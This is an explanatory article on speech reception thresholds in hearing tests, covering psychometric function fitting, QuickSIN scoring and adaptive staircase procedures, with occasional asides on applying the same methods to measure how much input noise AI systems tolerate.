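# Speech-in-noise thresholds as a measure of how much input noise an AI system tolerates

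## What is a speech-in-noise threshold, and why is it set at 50% correct?

A speech-in-noise test measures how well a listener understands speech in background noise. The listener hears a recorded sentence, word or string of digits mixed with noise and repeats it, and the tester counts how much was correct. Audiologists, the clinicians who assess hearing, usually summarize the result as the ratio of speech to noise at which the listener gets half of the material right. Difficulty following speech in noise is the main complaint of people who seek treatment for hearing loss, and pure-tone tests in a quiet room predict this difficulty poorly.

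The same procedure can be used to test machines. An engineer can play the same mixtures to a speech recogniser, or add other kinds of noise to an AI model's image or text inputs, and look for the noise level at which half of the answers are right. Whether this threshold means the same thing for a machine as for a person depends on the assumptions behind the human test.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and the speech reception threshold

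The decibel (dB) is a logarithmic unit for ratios. A difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the speech level minus the noise level, both in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger, so a lower SNR makes the test harder.

In *Development of the Hearing In Noise Test*, Nilsson, Soli and Sullivan (1994) held the noise at 72 dB(A) and varied the level of the speech. The "A" means that frequencies are weighted roughly according to the ear's sensitivity. Listeners with normal hearing needed the speech at 69.08 dB(A), on average, to repeat half of the sentences. The SNR was therefore 69.08 − 72 = −2.92 dB, so the speech had about half the power of the noise.

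The speech reception threshold (SRT) is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which a listener gets 50% of the test items, such as sentences, right. A lower SRT is better. In an older use, the term refers to a threshold for speech in quiet, which is a sound level rather than a ratio. Clinics have long measured that threshold with lists of two-syllable words.

The version of the test that uses sentences in noise originated with Reinier Plomp and A. M. Mimpen in the Netherlands. Plomp's 1978 model expressed the handicap of a hearing loss through the 50% level of speech recognition, which, according to Theunissen (2009), created a need for a reliable way to measure that level. *Improving the Reliability of Testing the Speech Reception Threshold for Sentences* (Plomp and Mimpen, 1979) presented a test made up of ten lists of 13 carefully selected sentences each. Nilsson and colleagues put the standard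 deviation of its measurement error at 0.9 dB. *Development and validation of an automatic speech-in-noise screening test by telephone* (2004) still used the Dutch sentence test as the standard for checking a new one.

### Half of what?

An SRT is specific to the speech material used to measure it, and four kinds of material are common. Everyday sentences, such as "The airport was closed because of the bad weather," are natural and rich in context. Matrix sentences, such as "Lucas buys ten red bicycles," have a fixed grammar and draw each word from a short list, so they are grammatically correct but unpredictable. Digit triplets are three spoken digits in a row, simple enough for a three-minute telephone test. In tests with keywords in babble, the listener repeats sentences spoken over several other voices, and the tester counts only the important words.

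The scoring rule matters as much as the speech material. In *Effect of Speech Material and Scoring Method on Psychometric Curves*, Stronks, van Deurzen and colleagues (2025) gave three Dutch-language tests to 18 people with typical hearing (average age 62) and 18 users of cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. They scored every response both by the share of words or digits that were right and by whether the whole sentence or digit triplet was right. For the everyday sentences, only keywords counted under either rule.

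| Material | Typical hearing, by word or digit | Typical hearing, by whole item | Implant users, by word or digit | Implant users, by whole item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit triplets | −10.2 dB | −8.4 dB | −5.2 dB | −1.5 dB |
| Everyday sentences | −8.3 dB | −6.9 dB | 0.2 dB | 2.2 dB |
| Matrix sentences | −7.6 dB | −4.0 dB | 0.9 dB | 10.4 dB |

Whole-item scoring is stricter than word scoring because, at an SNR where listeners repeat half of the words correctly, they repeat fewer than half of the sentences without error. They therefore need a higher SNR to reach 50%. For implant users tested with matrix sentences, switching from word to sentence scoring raises the average SRT by 9.5 dB, even though the listeners and their responses are the same. An SRT is thus close to meaningless unless it is reported with its test material and scoring rule, and the same will hold for a machine.

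### Why testers report a level and not a percentage

Percentage correct at a single SNR is simpler to measure than a threshold, but it can hide differences between listeners when scores are near 0% or 100%. Take two listeners with SRTs of −7 and −4 dB, and suppose that near threshold each one's score rises by 15 percentage points per dB. At an SNR of +5 dB, both would get more than 99% of items right and would most likely score 20 on a list of 20 sentences, which is a ceiling effect. At −15 dB, both would get less than 1% right and most likely score zero, which is a floor effect. The 3 dB difference shows only at SNRs between these extremes. At −5.5 dB, for example, the better listener scores about 71% and the other about 29%.

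No single SNR suits every listener, because listeners differ by much more than 3 dB in the SNR they need. Hu, Swanson and Heller (2015), in *A Statistical Method for the Analysis of Speech Intelligibility Tests*, give this as the reason for measuring each subject's SRT when comparing the sound processing in hearing devices. A threshold test fixes the score and finds the SNR that produces it. Unlike a percent-correct score, the SNR has no upper or lower limit.

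Ceiling effects cause problems in clinics too. Nilsson and colleagues designed the Hearing in Noise Test to adjust the speech level to the listener's performance, but clinics often played its sentences in quiet or at one fixed SNR. The National Academies' *Characteristics and Limitations of the Hearing in Noise Test* cites a study of 206 adults with hearing loss, most of them implant users, in which 28% scored 100% on these sentences in quiet, so the test could not measure any further improvement in their hearing.

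### The psychometric function

The curve that links SNR to score is the psychometric function. It gives the probability p(x) of a correct response at each stimulus level x, and for speech in noise it is S-shaped: near the bottom when noise drowns the speech, near the top when the speech is clear, and steep in between. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it in a general form that separates the listener's hearing from guesses and slips:

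p(x) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x)

Here g is the guess rate, the share correct when no signal gets through. In a task with two possible answers it is 0.5. When a listener has to repeat a free sentence it is practically zero. The lapse rate l is the share wrong when the signal is perfectly clear, for instance because the listener's attention wandered. F(x) rises from 0 to 1 and describes the part that depends on the stimulus. Several S-shaped curves can serve as F, and a common choice is the logistic function:

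F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4s(x − T)))

T is the threshold, the SNR at which F equals one half, and s is the slope of F at that point. The steepness of F at any SNR is 4s·F·(1 − F), and the factor of 4 makes this equal s when F is one half. If s is 0.15 per dB, each extra decibel of SNR near the threshold raises F by about 15 percentage points.

For a listener with T = −7 dB, s = 0.15 per dB and no guesses or lapses, the score at −9 dB is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. At −7 dB it is 50%, and at −5 dB it is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. An increase of 4 dB takes this listener from missing most of the items to getting most of them right.

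Measured slopes vary widely. MacPherson and Akeroyd (2014), in *Variations in the slope of the psychometric functions for speech intelligibility*, fitted a logistic curve to 885 sets of data from 139 studies and found slopes from 1% to 44% per dB, with a median of 6.6%. The slope depended strongly on the type and number of competing sounds. In the experiment by Stronks and colleagues, which used steady noise and scored words or digits, average slopes ranged from 17% to 21% per dB for people with typical hearing and from 8% to 13% per dB for implant users.

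### Why 50% is convenient

A test score is always a little off because it rests on a limited number of trials, each of which is one presentation of one item at one level, together with the response. The resulting error in the threshold, in decibels, is the error in the score divided by the steepness of the curve. An error in the score therefore hardly changes the threshold estimate where the curve is steep, but a single unlucky answer can change it by several decibels where the curve is nearly flat.

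There is a complication, since chance error in the score is itself largest at 50%. With n independent trials, the standard error of a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which peaks at p = 0.5. The steepness wins, however. With no guesses or lapses, dividing the one by the other gives

error in dB = 1 / (4s √(n F(1 − F)))

and this is smallest when F = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2s√n). For the listener with T = −7 dB and s = 0.15 per dB, 20 trials at a single level give these values, on the assumption that the tester already knows the slope:

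| SNR | Expected score | Steepness, points per dB | Standard error of score, points | Same error in dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 dB | 50% | 15.0 | 11.2 | 0.75 |
| −5 dB | 77% | 10.7 | 9.4 | 0.88 |
| −3 dB | 92% | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1.35 |
| −1 dB | 97% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.32 |

The score at −1 dB is three times as precise as the score at −7 dB, but the threshold estimate it gives is only a third as precise. The values below the threshold mirror those above it. In *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, Levitt (1971) also concluded, for a curve based on the normal distribution, that a tester who wants only the midpoint should place the trials there. Fixed-level and adaptive procedures address how to do this without knowing the threshold in advance.

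By the same formula, a shallower slope makes the threshold estimate less precise. With the median slope found by MacPherson and Akeroyd, 0.066 per dB, 20 trials at the threshold leave a standard error of about 1.7 dB instead of 0.75 dB. The tester would need about five times as many trials to get back to 0.75 dB.

The advantage of testing at exactly 50% is small and depends on the curve being symmetric. Stronks and colleagues fitted an asymmetric curve, whose steepest point lies at about 37% correct when there are no guesses or lapses, and found that the slope there differed little from the slope at 50%. As the table shows, even testing at 77% loses little precision. There are also reasons to test at higher scores. Schmid (2023), in *BPACE*, points out that being tested near the threshold takes effort and may cause stress. SNRs in everyday places also lie mostly between 0 and 15 dB, well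 above the thresholds of people with normal hearing, who would not put up for long with a conversation in which they caught half of the words. Choosing 50% is a decision about measurement, so the threshold does not mark the point at which hearing becomes good enough.

### When 50% correct is not the midpoint

Guesses raise the bottom of the curve, and lapses lower the top. At the threshold T, where F is one half, the score is (1 + g − l)/2, which equals 50% only if the guess rate and the lapse rate are equal, as when both are zero. In a task with two alternatives and no lapses, the score at T is 75%. Under the same curve, no finite SNR gives a score of 50% in that task, because a listener who hears nothing also gets half of the answers right. Wichmann and Hill therefore define the threshold as the point where F = 0.5 and derive the percentage correct from it.

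In general the 50%-correct point lies at

x₅₀ = T + ln((0.5 − g)/(0.5 − l)) / (4s)

With four alternatives (g = 0.25), no lapses and s = 0.15 per dB, the 50% correct point falls about 1.2 dB below T. The multiple-choice format therefore improves the listener's measured threshold without any change in hearing.

Lapses have the opposite effect, and for some listeners it is large. Wichmann and Hill capped the lapse rate at 0.06 in their fits, and regarded a higher real rate as a sign that the observer needed encouragement or replacement. But an implant user may miss far more than 6% of words in quiet while paying full attention. Dingemanse and Goedegebure (2020), in *Efficient Adaptive Speech Reception Threshold Measurements Using Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, therefore model a listener with a true lapse rate of 2% and a separate maximum score in quiet that varies from person to person.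 The simpler formula combines both in a single lapse rate, l.

If a listener's maximum score is 70% correct, with T and s as before, the whole curve is flatter. The 50% point lies 1.5 dB above T, on a flatter part of the curve, and 20 trials there give a standard error of 1.3 dB instead of 0.75 dB. If the maximum is 55%, the 50% point is 3.8 dB above T and the standard error grows to about 4 dB. If the maximum is 50% or less, there is no SRT. Dingemanse and Goedegebure simulated implant users and found that the bias and spread of the estimates became unacceptably large once the maximum score in quiet fell below 70%. An AI model that gets a third of its questions wrong with no noise added has the same problem, because its maximum score is about 67%.

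### The assumption of independent trials

All of the standard errors above depend on the assumptions that every trial at a given level has the same probability p(x) of success and that the outcome of one trial carries no information about the outcome of another. The trials are then independent Bernoulli draws, like tosses of one biased coin, and the number correct out of n follows the binomial distribution. Wichmann and Hill's fitting method is based on the same assumptions.

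Levitt spells out what testers usually assume, whether they fix the levels beforehand or adapt them:

- the expected share of correct responses rises steadily with the stimulus level;
- the curve does not shift or change shape during the test;
- the curve has a specific mathematical form;
- responses are independent of each other and of the stimuli that came before.

Levitt considers only the first of these essential for a simple staircase, which makes the next trial harder after a correct response and easier after an error. A staircase may therefore settle near the right level even when responses depend on one another. But the usual formulas for its precision require independent responses, because they count each trial as a separate piece of evidence.

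Designers of hearing tests try to make their items roughly equal in difficulty. For the Hearing in Noise Test, Nilsson and colleagues played a large set of sentences at the same SNR, made the difficult ones louder and the easy ones softer, and repeated this seven times with 78 listeners in all. The standard deviation of the scores across sentences fell from 34 to 25 percentage points. Some of the remaining variation must be chance, given how few listeners took part in each round, but the sentences still differed considerably in difficulty. Unequal difficulty does not by itself make trials dependent if each trial draws a new item at random. The probability of success is then the average over the whole pool, although the curve of score against SNR is shallower than it would be with equal items. Repeating an item can make trials dependent because speech is easier to recognise on a second hearing,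 so Nilsson and colleagues require different material on every trial.

The words in a sentence are not independent, because a listener who has caught the first few can often work out the others. Hu and colleagues found that sentence scores near the speech reception threshold (SRT) cluster at 0% and 100%, with few near 50%, so a six-word sentence does not count as six independent trials.

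## How is the threshold found by testing at fixed noise levels?

The most direct way to find a threshold is to measure the score at several signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs), fit a curve to the scores and find where the curve crosses 50%. Psychologists call this the method of constant stimuli. The tester chooses all the levels before the test begins and doesn't change them in response to the listener's answers.

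### Choosing the levels and the order

The levels should bracket the threshold, so that the hardest produce mostly errors and the easiest mostly correct answers. Stronks and colleagues tested at seven SNRs, which were the speech reception threshold (SRT) they expected from earlier studies and the levels 3, 6 and 9 dB above and below it. At each SNR they played a list of ten sentences or twelve digit triplets. The expected SRT was sometimes far from the measured one. For implant users listening to everyday sentences, they expected +8 dB, but the average was 2.2 dB. They sometimes had to adjust the planned SNRs, especially for people with typical hearing, whose curves rise so steeply that widely spaced levels can miss most of the rise.

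The tester presents the noise levels in random order. If the test always ran from easy to hard, the effects of practice and fatigue would be mixed up with the effect of the noise. Stronks and colleagues randomized the sequence of SNRs for each participant. *Effects of reverberation on speech intelligibility in noise for hearing-impaired listeners* used a French matrix test with ten sentences at each of five SNRs. It randomized the SNR from one sentence to the next, so listeners could not know how hard the next sentence would be.

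### Fitting the curve

Each score contains some chance error, so testers do not simply join the points. They look for the psychometric function that best explains all the answers together, usually by maximum likelihood. For any candidate threshold T and slope s, the logistic function gives a probability p(x) of a correct answer at each level x, and from these follows the probability of the answers that the listener actually gave. The best estimates are the T and s that make this probability as high as possible. With nᵢ trials and kᵢ correct answers at level xᵢ, a computer maximizes the logarithm of the probability:

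log-likelihood = Σ [kᵢ ln p(xᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − p(xᵢ))]

Each trial adds one term to the log-likelihood, so a noise level with more trials has more influence on the fit. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which is correct only if the trials are independent.

Suppose a listener hears 20 sentences at each of five SNRs, and the tester assumes that the listener never guesses or lapses.

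| SNR | Sentences correct (invented) | Share correct | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11 dB | 1 of 20 | 5% | 5% |
| −9 dB | 4 of 20 | 20% | 18% |
| −7 dB | 9 of 20 | 45% | 46% |
| −5 dB | 15 of 20 | 75% | 77% |
| −3 dB | 19 of 20 | 95% | 93% |

The fit gives a slope s of 0.17 per dB and a threshold T of −6.8 dB. T is also the SRT because the tester assumed no guesses or lapses. A threshold of −8 dB with the same slope would make these counts about 115 times less probable. The standard error is about 0.4 dB for the threshold and 0.03 per dB for the slope.

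Assuming that the listener never lapses can distort the fitted slope. Suppose the tester adds 20 sentences at +5 dB and the listener, distracted for a moment, misses one. On the fitted curve, the chance of missing any one sentence at that level is about 3 in 10,000, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate the error. The slope drops from 0.17 to 0.13 per dB. The threshold moves by only about 0.1 dB because the trials around it constrain it. Testers who care about the slope therefore usually let the lapse rate vary within limits or fix it at a small value above zero.

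Each extra parameter makes the search harder. The search can stop at a local maximum, where small changes make the fit worse but a better fit exists elsewhere (*How a Maximum-Likelihood fit may fail*, a guide to the Palamedes software for fitting such curves). One safeguard is to start the search from several points. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) ran each fit from 20 random starting points and kept the best.

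### QuickSIN, a one-minute test with fixed levels

A hundred sentences are too many for a routine hearing appointment, so the Quick Speech-in-Noise test, or QuickSIN, uses six. A woman speaks the sentences over a babble of four other talkers, and the listener repeats as much as possible. The first sentence has an SNR of 25 dB, and the SNR drops by 5 dB with each sentence, reaching 0 dB at the sixth. Each sentence has five keywords worth one point each, so the maximum score is 30.

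When a test uses only one sentence at each noise level, an unusually hard or easy sentence would distort the result. To prevent this, Killion, Niquette and colleagues (*Development of a Quick Speech-In-Noise Test*, 2004) adjusted the talker's level sentence by sentence until people with normal hearing scored 50%. They then discarded sentences that were still unusually hard or easy, or on which listeners' scores varied too much. This left 12 lists of equal difficulty.

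Unlike the method of constant stimuli, QuickSIN always runs from easy to hard. Listeners learn from the instructions that the other talkers will gradually get louder. The tester also doesn't need to fit a curve, because the threshold can be calculated from the total score by subtraction.

### Where the scoring rule comes from

The rule is a case of the Spearman-Kärber method, which estimates a threshold without assuming a particular curve. Suppose each word has its own threshold for a given listener, so that the listener repeats the word correctly at any SNR above it and misses the word at any SNR below it. If the listener gets 80% of words right at 10 dB and 40% at 5 dB, then 40% of the words have thresholds between 5 and 10 dB. The method places all of these thresholds at the midpoint, 7.5 dB. It does the same for every other pair of neighbouring levels, then takes the average threshold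 over all words as the 50% point.

Let x₁ be the highest SNR, d the step between levels and p₁, p₂ and so on the shares correct, from the easiest level down. Most terms in the average cancel, which leaves

50% point = x₁ + d/2 − d(p₁ + p₂ + …)

If there are w words at each level and C is the total number correct, the shares add up to C/w, so

50% point = x₁ + d/2 − dC/w

In QuickSIN, x₁ is 25 dB, d is 5 dB and w is 5. Each correct word then lowers the estimate by exactly 1 dB, and the 50% point, which the test's makers call SNR-50, is

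SNR-50 = 25 + 2.5 − C = 27.5 − C

Interacoustics Academy's *QuickSIN* (2025), a training article from a maker of hearing-test equipment, checks the formula with a simple case. A listener who repeats every word down to 15 dB and none at lower levels gets 15 words right. The formula gives a threshold of 12.5 dB, halfway between the last level with a perfect score (15 dB) and the first with a score of zero (10 dB).

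Other tests use the same formula with different numbers. The Words-in-Noise test starts at 24 dB and drops by 4 dB after every five words, so each correct word lowers the threshold by 0.8 dB, and the threshold is 26 − 0.8C. *On the Difference of Scoring in Speech in Babble Tests* describes a Greek test with ten words at each of five SNRs from +7 to −1 dB, so its threshold is 8 − 0.2C.

QuickSIN results usually appear as SNR loss, which is how much more favourable an SNR the listener needs than a person with normal hearing. Normal-hearing listeners typically need about +2 dB to get half of the keywords, so

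SNR loss = 27.5 − C − 2 = 25.5 − C

If a listener repeats 5, 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 keywords, from the easiest sentence to the hardest (again invented numbers), the total is 22, the SNR-50 is 5.5 dB and the SNR loss is 3.5 dB. Interacoustics Academy classes a loss of up to 3 dB as normal, 3 to 7 dB as mild, 7 to 15 dB as moderate and above 15 dB as severe, so this listener has a mild loss.

The subtraction removes differences that affect all listeners equally. In an example from GN Otometrics' *OTOsuite and the QuickSIN Module User Guide* (2012), switching to a male talker and easier sentences lowered the normal SNR-50 from +2 to −3 dB with the same babble. A patient whose SNR-50 also falls by 5 dB keeps the same SNR loss. The reference value of 2 dB is approximate, though. *Cortical-brainstem interplay during speech perception in older adults* (Lai, Alain and Bidelman, 2023) reports an average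 SNR loss of 1.1 dB in 13 older adults with normal hearing, and *Musical Experience and the Aging Auditory System* (Parbery-Clark, Strait and colleagues, 2011) reports 0.5 dB in non-musicians aged 45 to 65.

A single list gives only a rough figure. Killion and colleagues put the standard deviation of single-list scores at 1.4 dB for people with hearing loss, so the 95% confidence interval is ±2.7 dB. The listener with a measured loss of 3.5 dB could have a true loss anywhere from about 1 to 6 dB. According to GN Otometrics, averaging four lists narrows the interval to ±1.4 dB. If a clinician compares two hearing aids using one list each, the scores must differ by at least 3.9 dB for the clinician to be 95% confident that the difference is real.

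### What the sum assumes

The Spearman-Kärber sum assumes that the listener gets nearly everything right at the highest SNR and nearly nothing right at the lowest. The test doesn't measure thresholds outside its range, so the sum places them half a step beyond the nearest end. In QuickSIN, this assigns a threshold of 27.5 dB to the share of words missed at 25 dB, and −2.5 dB to the share correct at 0 dB.

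Listeners who make errors even in easy conditions violate the first part of the assumption. A second listener might do exactly as well as the one above at 10, 5 and 0 dB but miss one keyword in each of the three easiest sentences. Both listeners fall from 80% correct at 10 dB to 40% at 5 dB, so both reach 50% at the same SNR between those levels. But the second listener's total is 19 instead of 22, which raises the estimated SNR-50 from 5.5 dB to 8.5 dB, even though the three extra errors have little to do with noise. The same would happen to a speech recogniser that makes mistakes on clean recordings.

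Very good listeners violate the second part. Someone who gets half of the keywords at 2 dB is unlikely to get none at 0 dB, although *Auditory discrimination and frequency modulation learning in schizophrenia patients* treats 0 dB as a level at which floor effects are expected. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the best score was an SNR loss of −2.5 dB, averaged over four lists, which means 28 of 30 words correct per list. Even if all of this listener's errors came at 0 dB, they still got three of the five words right at that level.

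The lowest SNR-50 that QuickSIN can give is −2.5 dB, for a perfect score, and its estimates become too high well before that limit is reached. For a listener with a true threshold of −4 dB and a slope of 0.1 per dB, the expected total is about 29 words, which gives an estimate of −1.5 dB. Few patients have thresholds that low, but the limit matters when engineers give the test to speech recognisers.

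### Fixed and adaptive levels on the same material

A test can also be adaptive, choosing each new level based on the listener's earlier answers. Vanthornhout, Decruy and Francart (2019), in *Effect of Task and Attention on Neural Tracking of Speech*, used both fixed and adaptive procedures with the Flemish matrix test, scored by word. Their 19 listeners were young and had normal hearing. Eight heard sentence lists at fixed SNRs between −12 and −3 dB, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each person's scores. For the other 11, they switched to three adaptive runs, aimed at 29%, 50% and 71% correct, "to speed up the recordings". The average SRT was −8.03 dB and the average slope was 14.1% per dB.

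These averages cover all listeners, and no listener did both versions, so the study shows that researchers treat the two methods as interchangeable but does not test whether they are. *Applicability and Normative Data for an Arabic Matrix Sentence Test* comes closer to testing this. It reports a mean SRT of −6.7 dB with adaptive levels and −7.2 dB with fixed ones. The paper attributes the difference to the different estimation methods and to practice, since listeners did the fixed-level part later in the session. Half a decibel is small compared with the error of a single QuickSIN list, but it could matter when comparing two groups or systems tested by different methods.

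### What the extra trials buy

Stronks and colleagues chose fixed levels, although each of their three tests comes with an adaptive protocol, because they wanted the whole curve and not only its midpoint. Trials well away from the threshold reveal the slope, and trials at easy levels reveal the lapse rate. Fixed levels also let a researcher compare conditions at the same SNR, which is why the French matrix study used them. The benefit that listeners get from brief dips in the noise depends on the SNR, so measuring each condition at its own threshold would have mixed the effect of the dips with the effect of the SNR.

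Scores at several levels can also show that the curve does not have the expected shape. In depth perception, performance improves as the difference between the two eyes' images grows, but it can fall again when the difference becomes too large. Chopin and colleagues simulated observers whose performance rises and then falls in this way, and estimated their thresholds with one fixed-level and five adaptive methods. The median error was above 4,000% for all six methods when they used a curve that only rises, and below 5% when they used one that can also fall. Testing at fixed levels therefore helps avoid this error only if the tester looks at the raw scores before choosing a curve.

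The drawback of this method is that many trials provide little information about the threshold. In the invented example above, 55 sentences played exactly at the threshold would have located it as precisely as the 100 sentences spread over five levels, provided the slope was already known. That loss is modest, but only because the levels were well placed. If the tester had guessed 6 dB too high and used SNRs from −5 to +3 dB, the same 100 sentences would have given a standard error of about 1.3 dB instead of 0.4 dB. A guess that far off is realistic, since Stronks and colleagues were off by almost as much for their implant users.

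Fixed levels lose much more precision when the tester has little idea where the threshold lies. For observers with ordinary rising curves, Chopin and colleagues found the best adaptive methods 3.6 times as precise as fixed levels after 120 trials. Their nine fixed levels spanned a factor of 3,000 in stimulus size to cover both normal and severely impaired vision. They note that a typical experiment would concentrate its levels around the likely threshold and use more trials, so the figure overstates the disadvantage in ordinary use.

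Some researchers combine adaptive testing with testing at fixed levels. In *Preferred auditory temporal processing regimes and auditory-motor synchronization*, a study of how well people notice differences in the rate of sounds, each participant first completed an adaptive run. The researchers then set seven fixed levels at 0.2 to 3 times that person's threshold and ran 30 trials at each.

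## How do adaptive procedures find the threshold with fewer trials?

An adaptive procedure uses the listener's earlier answers to choose the next signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), so most trials end up near the threshold even if the first guess was poor. Treutwein (1995) reviewed these procedures and found "a bewildering variety", some of which differ only slightly. The simplest procedure changes the SNR by one step after every answer.

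### The one-up, one-down staircase

The tester makes the next trial one step harder after a correct answer and one step easier after an error. This method is called a staircase because a plot of the difficulty levels goes up and down in steps.

Several groups developed the method independently in the 1940s, and Dixon and Mood published a standard account in 1948. One early use was testing explosives. An engineer wants to find the height from which a dropped weight makes half of the samples explode, and can use each sample only once. If a sample explodes, the engineer drops the weight from a lower height onto the next one. If it doesn't, the next drop is from higher up. Hearing tests have a similar problem, because a sentence is easier to understand the second time a listener hears it.

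Here is an invented run of ten sentences that starts at 0 dB and uses 2 dB steps:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR (dB) | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | not played |

The first four levels depend mostly on the starting level, so the tester leaves them out and averages the rest. The listener never hears trial 11, but the tester includes its level because it reflects the answer to trial 10. The seven levels from trial 5 to trial 11 add up to −42 dB, so the speech reception threshold (SRT) is −6 dB.

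Another common estimate is the average level at the reversals, the points where the staircase changes direction. In this run the reversals are at −6, −4, −8 and −4 dB, which average −5.5 dB. Levitt recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals, so ten trials are too few for this method. He cites sampling studies in which such averages were more efficient than a maximum-likelihood fit in experiments of under 30 trials, provided the psychometric function was roughly symmetric. Statisticians have since found several sources of bias in these averages.

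To see why the staircase settles near 50%, suppose the listener answers correctly with probability p(x) at level x. With steps of d decibels, the level falls by d with probability p(x) and rises by d with probability 1 − p(x). On average it changes by

d(1 − p(x)) − d·p(x) = d(1 − 2p(x))

This average change is zero only where p(x) = 0.5. The listener in the earlier example has a threshold of −7 dB and a slope of 0.15 per dB. At −5 dB this listener gets 77% right, so a staircase with 2 dB steps moves down by 1.1 dB on average. At −9 dB the listener gets 23% right, and the staircase moves up by the same amount.

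Every answer changes the level, but in a long run for this listener, about 87% of the trials fall at −9, −7 or −5 dB if the steps happen to include −7 dB. Each trial then provides, on average, 76% as much information about the threshold as a trial at −7 dB, assuming that answers are independent and the tester knows the slope. Five fixed levels from −11 to −3 dB provide 61%. If the tester guesses 6 dB too high and uses five levels from −5 to +3 dB, they provide only 23%, whereas a staircase that starts 6 dB too high can correct the mistake in three steps. The staircase therefore saves a modest number of trials compared with well-chosen fixed levels, and its main benefit is protection against a bad guess.

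A staircase also follows a threshold that drifts during the test, for instance as a listener tires. But its trials cluster around the midpoint, so they provide little information about the slope, and the level where it settles can shift if a listener's answers depend on one another. Listeners who work out the rule can also anticipate the next level, so Levitt suggests running two staircases at once and switching between them at random.

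### Staircases that settle above or below 50%

The simple staircase fails when the listener chooses between two answers, because the score is then above 50% at every SNR and the level keeps drifting down. Levitt's transformed up-down rules solve this by requiring more than one correct answer before the test gets harder.

Under the two-down, one-up rule, the level falls after two correct answers in a row and rises after any error. The probability of two correct answers is p². The level rises if the first answer is wrong, or if the first is right and the second wrong, so the probability of a rise is

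(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p²

The staircase settles at the level where a fall and a rise are equally likely. If a fall requires two correct answers in a row and p is the probability of a correct answer, then p² = 0.5 and p = 0.707. If a fall requires three, p³ = 0.5 and p = 0.794.

The last column of this table gives the distance from the SRT for a listener with a slope of 0.15 per dB and no guesses or lapses:

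| Rule | Condition | Score where it settles | Distance from the SRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One down, one up | p = 0.5 | 50% | 0 dB |
| Two down, one up | p² = 0.5 | 70.7% | +1.5 dB |
| Three down, one up | p³ = 0.5 | 79.4% | +2.2 dB |
| Four down, one up | p⁴ = 0.5 | 84.1% | +2.8 dB |
| One down, two up | (1 − p)² = 0.5 | 29.3% | −1.5 dB |

The same listener's measured threshold can thus differ by more than 4 dB depending on the rule. In a task with two alternatives, where the midpoint of the curve is at 75% correct, the two-down rule settles only about 0.6 dB below that midpoint and the three-down rule about 0.6 dB above it.

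Unequal steps can also change the target. If upward steps are three times as large as downward steps, the movements balance when 75% of answers are correct, because correct answers are then three times as common as errors.

Levitt describes another rule that keeps the target at 50% but helps with listeners who make errors even in easy conditions. The tester takes the majority result of up to three trials at each level. If p is the probability of a correct answer on one trial, the probability of a correct majority is p²(3 − 2p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and about 0.9 when p is 0.8. In a study of speech intelligibility where scores levelled off at about 80%, this widened the range over which the curve was roughly symmetric, so the staircase wasted fewer trials.

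These rules use several trials for each change of level, so they move more slowly than the simple staircase, but they remain popular because they are easy to run. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB*, a paper on a free online tool for hearing experiments, reports that these rules proved very reliable in comparisons with newer procedures, and that later proposals for improving them had little effect on everyday laboratory practice.

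### Step size and starting level

Large steps bring the staircase to the threshold quickly but then overshoot it, so many trials fall too far from it to be useful. Small steps stay close to the threshold but take a long time to reach it. Many procedures therefore begin with large steps and then reduce them.

Robbins and Monro proposed one such scheme in 1951, in which the step after trial n is c/n. The best value of c is 0.5 divided by the slope of the curve near the target. For a slope of 0.15 per dB, c is 3.3 dB, so the first three steps are 3.3, 1.7 and 1.1 dB.

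Starting with steps that are too small is far worse than starting with steps that are too large. Levitt reports that doubling the best initial step reduces efficiency by 25%, while halving it eliminates nearly all of it, because the shrinking steps may never reach the threshold. If a run starts 6 dB too high, three steps cover the distance when the first is the best size. If the first step is half that size, the listener needs about 20 correct answers in a row. Levitt advises testers who are in doubt to choose the larger step. Changing the step after every trial was awkward with the equipment of the time, but he notes that halving it once, after the third run of moves in one direction, works almost as well if the tester has a rough idea of the threshold and slope.

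The starting level matters most for listeners who make errors even without noise. Suppose a listener's score never rises above 80%. Far above the threshold, one answer in five sends the staircase back up, so with 2 dB steps it moves down by only 1.2 dB per trial on average. Far below the threshold, it moves up by the full 2 dB. A run that starts too high therefore takes longer to reach the threshold than one that starts too low.

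Dingemanse and Goedegebure found this pattern in their simulations of cochlear-implant users. Starting below the threshold gave estimates with almost no bias. Starting above it is more comfortable for implant users, but when runs of 26 sentences started more than 4 dB above the threshold, the average error exceeded their limit of 0.85 dB whatever step sizes they used. For simulated listeners with normal hearing, the starting level made almost no difference.

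### The Hearing in Noise Test

The Hearing in Noise Test (HINT) of Nilsson and colleagues applies the one-up, one-down rule to the level of the speech. A response counts as correct only if the whole sentence is right. The level changes in 4 dB steps for the first four sentences, to get near the threshold, and in 2 dB steps after that.

The test has 25 lists of ten sentences, and each list has a similar mix of speech sounds. A clinic can therefore measure a patient's threshold many times, for example with different hearing-aid settings, without repeating a sentence. One list takes less than two minutes, according to the National Academies.

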